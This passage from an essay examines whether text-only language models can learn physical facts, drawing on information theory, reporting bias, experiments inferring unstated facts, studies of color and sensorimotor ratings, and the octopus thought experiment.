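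For the natural sciences, the evidence is mixed. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific events into questions. On events after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the approach that led to an advance 79.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing among the four options. But it was right only 49.1% of the time about whether a described result would appear by a certain date, which is worse than the 57.0% it would have scored by always answering "no".

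One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of opioid drug strengthens pain relief in mice without worse effects on breathing and the heart. They did, but GPT-5.4 answered no because such a specific finding seemed unlikely to appear by then. That is a judgment about how often scientists publish such findings, and someone who knew pharmacology very well might have made it too. BrainBench avoids this problem by asking models to choose between two possible results of an experiment that took place. Poor scores on questions like this one are therefore weak evidence that the models lack knowledge of nature, although they undermine any general claim that good text predictors can foresee events.

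Further training can also improve a model's forecasts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked models with 8 billion parameters which of two research ideas would score better on a test. Before training for this task, the models were right only 20% to 30% of the time, corrected for their tendency to favor an answer because of its position. After training, they matched or exceeded GPT-5 on some tests. Without experiments on what the models represented before this training, we can't tell whether it taught them something about research or how to use what they had already learned from text.

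*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers published after the model's training cutoff, but none of their data. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. Yet for non-null findings, it correctly predicted the direction of the effect and its statistical significance 83% of the time. Some of these predictions may be easier than they seem, because researchers usually investigate links they have reason to expect. A question about smoking and lung function, for example, already suggests the answer.

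The researchers then selected 25 tasks, giving lower priority to findings that GPT-6 Sol could predict from the question. To pass most of these tasks, a system had to give a number within the margin of error of the published estimate, or get the direction and significance right where the paper reported only an association. Eight systems passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks from prior knowledge alone. When they could download the public data and analyze it, their pass rates rose by an average of 47 percentage points, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 50.7% to 94.7%. Giving predictable findings lower priority makes prior knowledge look less useful than it would on a random sample of papers. But on findings that are hard to predict from the existing literature, the systems did much better when they could examine measurements, as Sutton would expect.

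## Facts that nobody writes down

Downloading the data helped the systems in BioStudyBench because measurements contain facts that nobody has yet put into words. Much of the physical world is never put into words. Premise 2 is that some next tokens depend on facts that the preceding text does not state. Many facts affect tokens in this way, but others affect no token, and the argument from good prediction to a world model does not apply to them.

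### No more information than the text contains

Suppose a bottle cap rolled behind somebody's fridge years ago and nobody has looked at it since. It could be lying printed side up or printed side down, and people would write exactly the same things either way. Training a language model on that text would therefore produce the same model in both cases, so nothing inside the model can indicate which way up the cap lies, however large the model is.

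The data-processing inequality extends this reasoning to facts that affect the text only slightly. Let W be the state of the world, T the training text and M the trained model. If the world affects the model only through the text, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T)

where I is again mutual information. No amount of processing can add information about the source of the data. Suppose the owner of the fridge peers behind it in bad light and writes down which side is up, but gets it wrong one time in four. The position of the cap is worth one bit, and the note contains only 0.19 bits about it. A model trained on the note can't contain more than that.

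Processing can still make information easier to use. The number 8633 already determines its factors, so a program that works out 89 and 97 adds no information, but it may save someone a lot of effort. A model may likewise contain conclusions that nobody has drawn, if they follow from what people have written.

The bound also assumes that the model gets information about the world only from text. If engineers built a simulation of gravity into a network, the network would have information about gravity before training began, and the limit would be the information in the text and the design together. Ordinary transformers have very little physics built in. Photographs and human ratings of a model's answers can also give a finished system information about the world.

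None of this establishes how much information about the world text contains. The inequality sets a ceiling, and the ceiling could be very high.

### Stated facts, traces and silence

Physical facts differ in how they affect what people write:

| Kind of fact | Example | What people write |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Water boils at about 85°C near the top of Mont Blanc | Textbooks and climbers give the temperature |
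| Unstated, but leaves traces | A dropped cup ends up below the hand that held it | "He let go of the cup and knelt to pick up the pieces" |
| Leaves no trace | A bottle cap behind a fridge lies printed side up | Nothing that depends on it |

A fact can leave traces in writing before anyone knows it. For example, 18th-century chemists recorded that metals gained weight when heated in air before they knew that the added weight came from oxygen.

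If a fact w leaves no trace, then for every possible text

P(next | text, w) = P(next | text)

Premise 3 requires an optimal predictor to exploit all the dependence between facts and tokens, but the tokens don't depend on the position of the cap. Its two positions belong to the same causal state, so storing the right one saves zero bits, however large the model is, and no model can learn it from the tokens. A rarely mentioned fact is different, because a small model may do better to leave it out while a larger one might store it.

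General regularities are much more likely to leave traces in text than particular facts. Dropped things fall in millions of stories, but the position of one bottle cap affects almost nothing. But a trace is useful only if a learner can interpret it, and what people choose to mention can make that difficult.

### Counting black sheep

A program that estimated how common events are by counting mentions of them would rank murder above breathing out. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports word and phrase counts for about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "exhaled" 169,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". The text also contained more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle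 crashes in 2006.

Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for this gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They attribute it to people leaving out what readers can take for granted and preferring to write about what interests them. For example, people mention when a man has one leg but not when he has two, and they mention a blue pencil more readily than a yellow one. An extreme case came from Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that period in its database were.

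More text of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose writers produce 10,000 sentences, each about one randomly chosen sheep. In one world, 5% of sheep are black, and writers mention the color of 30% of the black sheep but only 1% of the white ones. In another, half the sheep are black, and writers mention the color of 3% of the black sheep and 1.9% of the white ones. In both worlds, about 150 sentences call a sheep black and 95 call one white, so adding more such sentences wouldn't show which world they describe.

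| | 5% of sheep are black | 50% of sheep are black |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about black sheep | 500 | 5,000 |
| Of these, sentences that mention the color | 150 | 150 |
| Sentences about white sheep | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| Of these, sentences that mention the color | 95 | 95 |
| Share of color mentions that are "black" | 61% | 61% |

The counts are identical, so we can't tell from them which world the writers live in. There are three unknowns (the share of black sheep and the two rates of mention) but only two counts. Depending on the rates of mention, these counts are compatible with any share of black sheep from 1.5% to about 99%. A million times as many sentences would make the counts more precise but wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

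A language model trained on these sentences should give "black" a probability of 61% whenever the writer is about to name a color. This prediction is correct in both worlds, and the model can make it without representing how many sheep are black.

### Sentences that give the ordinary case away

Other kinds of sentence can distinguish the two worlds. Suppose that writers often describe groups of five sheep and call a sheep "the black one" or "the white one" only when no other sheep in the group is that color. If 5% of sheep are black, a group with a single black sheep is 19³, or 6,859, times as common as a group with a single white sheep. If half the sheep are black, the two are equally common. So "the white one" should be extremely rare in the first world and about as common as "the black one" in the second.

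Writers might find black sheep more interesting, and use "the black one" ten times as readily as "the white one" when each applies. That would change the ratios to 68,590 to 1 and 10 to 1, which are still easy to distinguish. Only an extremely strong preference could make the half-black world look like the other. A wool merchant's accounts would be even better evidence, because a merchant who has to list every fleece by color can't leave out the ordinary ones.

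Gordon and Van Durme list several constructions from which a program can work out what writers take for granted:

- "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person normally has two legs.
- "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.
- "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only if trees usually have branches.
- "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day.

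Gordon and Schubert had already used simple patterns like these to estimate how often people do everyday things, such as eating a sandwich or going to sleep. Researchers had to choose those patterns by hand. Training on next-token prediction rewards a language model for learning them without such help, because a model that has learned how often glasses break can better predict whether "but" or "and" follows "I dropped the glass".

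However, Gordon and Van Durme suspect that people never state some basic knowledge, because they are born with it or acquire it through physical contact with the world before they learn to speak. Their examples include the facts that solid objects persist over time and that nobody can walk through walls. Text still contains traces of these facts, as when a character in a story looks for the door, but the traces are indirect and a learner has to combine many of them.

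### A city identified from distances

Language models can piece together a fact from clues scattered across documents, at least in favorable conditions. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on documents that each gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and an unknown place with a label such as "City 50337". No document named or described the unknown place. If it was Paris, one document might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km.

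One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from another city gives a second circle that crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually determines which point is right. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't succeed by relying on a close neighbor, and they added noise to the distances. They trained each model on about 5,000 documents for each of the five places, which were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

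When the researchers then asked which city the label stood for, the models named it correctly 56% of the time on average. They also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries. The training documents contained nothing about food, so the models must have connected the new label with information they already had about the city.

The models probably didn't work this out on the spot from memorized documents. When the researchers gave an ordinary GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the documents in its prompt, without letting it write out its reasoning, it essentially failed. The further training seems to have changed what the models associated with the label.

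In another experiment, the traces were much weaker. Each model trained on the results of individual flips of one coin, which favored heads by an unstated amount. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The models didn't reliably state the right figure, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on.

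These results show that a model can learn an unstated fact in a form it can use to answer new questions. They don't establish how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers gave the models thousands of documents on a single narrow subject, all with the same label for the unknown place, whereas traces of a fact in web text are scattered among irrelevant pages under many different descriptions. The models also already represented the locations of the known cities well before this training. And the hidden facts were simple, such as a place, a probability or a short formula. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable on more complex structures, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

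### The color of a banana

Early studies of color found that language models had mostly absorbed the bias. In the Google Books collection, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana", because a writer who means a yellow banana just writes "banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often 521 common objects have each of 11 colors. They compared the answers with the colors that three families of text-only models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT) predicted for sentences such as "Most bananas are".

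On average, the models' predictions correlated more strongly with counts of phrases such as "green banana" (0.63) than with people's judgments (0.40 to 0.43). The correlation with people's judgments was lowest, by a small margin, for objects with a single typical color, such as carrots, whose color people have the least reason to mention. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, did better. After the researchers trained a small additional network on 311 of the objects, CLIP's predictions for other objects had a correlation of 0.64 with people's judgments, compared with 0.54 for GPT-2.

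Paik and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone. The best RoBERTa model came closer to people's judgments than the phrase counts did, so it must have learned something from other sentences. The models were also tiny by current standards, and two of the three families learned by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next token. The study is better evidence about what those models had learned than about what text contains.

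Text seems to contain a lot about how colors relate to one another. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites work in which language models internally arrange color words in a way that matches human perception, as in Sutskever's example of red and orange.

### Smells, textures and movements

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of facts that people seldom write down. The researchers used existing ratings of about 4,442 words. Thousands of people had rated how pleasant or exciting each word is, and how much they experience what it refers to through each of several senses and through actions with different parts of the body. The researchers gave four language models nearly the same instructions and compared the models' ratings with the people's.

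The models matched people best on qualities such as pleasantness, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. For each quality, the researchers also checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. It did in 16 of 28 comparisons for qualities that aren't tied to a particular sense or action, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

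GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had trained on images, whereas GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text. The table gives some of the correlations with people's average ratings for the two OpenAI models, partly from an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

| What people rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad the thing is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
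| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it with their feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for qualities closely related to sight, including touch. The strength of a quality's relation to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between these two models, and for 26% between PaLM and Gemini. This fits the idea that photographs supplied facts missing from the text.

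But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI has not published. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, an open model, performed comparably to GPT-4. They take this as further evidence of the gap on senses and movement, but since DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, its result also suggests that better training on text can achieve much of what they credit to images.

A poor rating doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that GPT-4o-mini's arrangement of English words by their sensory and bodily qualities had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's. Further training on people's ratings of other English words raised the correlation to 0.72, and even training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. Ratings of a couple of thousand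 words can teach a model how people use the scale, but they don't contain the answers for new words, so much of that information must have been in the model already.

It may not have come from ordinary text, because GPT-4o-mini also accepts images. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) points out that the ratings used to test large language models may also have been in their training data. Still, the results of Wu and colleagues make it hard to treat the size of a gap in ratings as a measure of how much information text lacks.

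The gap has persisted in newer systems when the task is more open. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. People tend to draw on bodily sensations, feelings and social situations, and the 21 recent models in the study differed from people in this respect by a large and consistent margin. The study also found features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to these kinds of experience. So the models may have learned about such experience but, like most writers, not mention it.

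Adding images doesn't remove reporting bias, because people also choose what to put in captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of captions in a collection of two billion describe a visible spatial relation, such as one thing being left of another. Someone who posts a photograph from a football match might write "at the game today!" without mentioning the number of spectators. Larger models and more captions did not make up for these omissions, but asking people for the missing facts did help. They then mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often when describing the same pictures.

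### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem of missing facts with a well-known thought experiment in 2020. Two people live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and pose as one of the islanders.

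The octopus goes undetected while the conversation stays on familiar subjects. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who has picked up some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon from them. The islanders had never discussed anything like this, and the octopus has no information about what sticks or bears are like, so it can't give useful advice.

The information bound supports this conclusion. If nothing in the messages depends on how strong a stick is or how a bear behaves, no amount of intelligence would let the octopus work these things out.

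The usual reply is that language models train on more text, and far more varied text. If the islanders exchange 10,000 words a day for ten years, they produce 36.5 million words. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are several hundred thousand times as much. More importantly, that text comes from people in very different situations, including hikers, zoologists, carpenters and people who have met bears. A model can combine what they wrote even if nobody has written about this exact emergency. *Language writ large* suggests that some of the apparent depth of ChatGPT's answers comes from constraints built into human language, which become available to a model at very large scale.

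This is a good reply to the claim that a learner from text must fail on any new physical question. It doesn't answer Bender and Koller's main argument, which was that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what words refer to. Adding more text doesn't change the kind of input the system receives. The reply also doesn't help with the bottle cap. If someone asks which side is up, a model trained on the whole internet is in the same position as the octopus.

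### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company called AMI, thinks text leaves out most of the world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He thinks language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but won't lead to real intelligence. AMI is building systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

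The amount of data alone isn't enough to support his argument. If a child is awake for 16,000 hours in four years and each eye sends the brain about one megabyte per second, the brain receives about 115 trillion bytes from the eyes. At 4.79 characters per token, Qwen3's training text contains about 170 trillion characters. Both contain a lot of repetition, so neither total measures how much there is to learn.

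LeCun's argument is stronger when it concerns physical detail. Suppose the glass from the earlier example breaks into 50 differently shaped pieces on a floor two metres square. Recording where each piece lies to the nearest centimetre takes about 15 bits per piece, or roughly 760 bits in all. "The glass fell and broke." had a total loss of 24 bits, so it can't supply more than 24 bits about anything. Someone who watches the glass fall can see where the pieces go, how high they bounce and how quickly they stop. The sentence includes almost none of this, and a longer description would add only a little.

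The strongest answer is that understanding the physical world doesn't require most of these details. A child who has watched a hundred glasses break doesn't remember where the pieces went either. Understanding depends on what the cases have in common, which affects far more text than any single case does. People have also spent centuries watching and measuring the world and writing down what they found. Textbooks contain the laws of motion, and engineering tables give the strength of glass and the friction between many pairs of surfaces. No child gets this information by watching. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out a model learning all of it from text.

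Qiu (2025) claims that structured, human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction alone. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind represent colors much as sighted people do, apparently because they learned about them from language. But blind people have other senses and can touch many of the things that others describe. Xu and colleagues accept that, in the limit, a system could piece together sensory knowledge from language alone, but they object that this is very inefficient because it takes vastly more words than a person encounters in a lifetime.

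LeCun's case holds up best for regularities that are familiar to everyone but too fine or too dull to describe. A wet towel over the back of a chair sags in a particular way, and slides off if too much of it hangs on one side. A writer might mention that the towel fell, but that records the regularity only very coarsely. Working out how the towel hangs from the laws of mechanics would require knowing the stiffness of wet cotton and its grip on painted wood, which few people have measured. And where no one's choice of words depends on how the towel hangs, a model can be completely wrong about it and still predict the text just as well.
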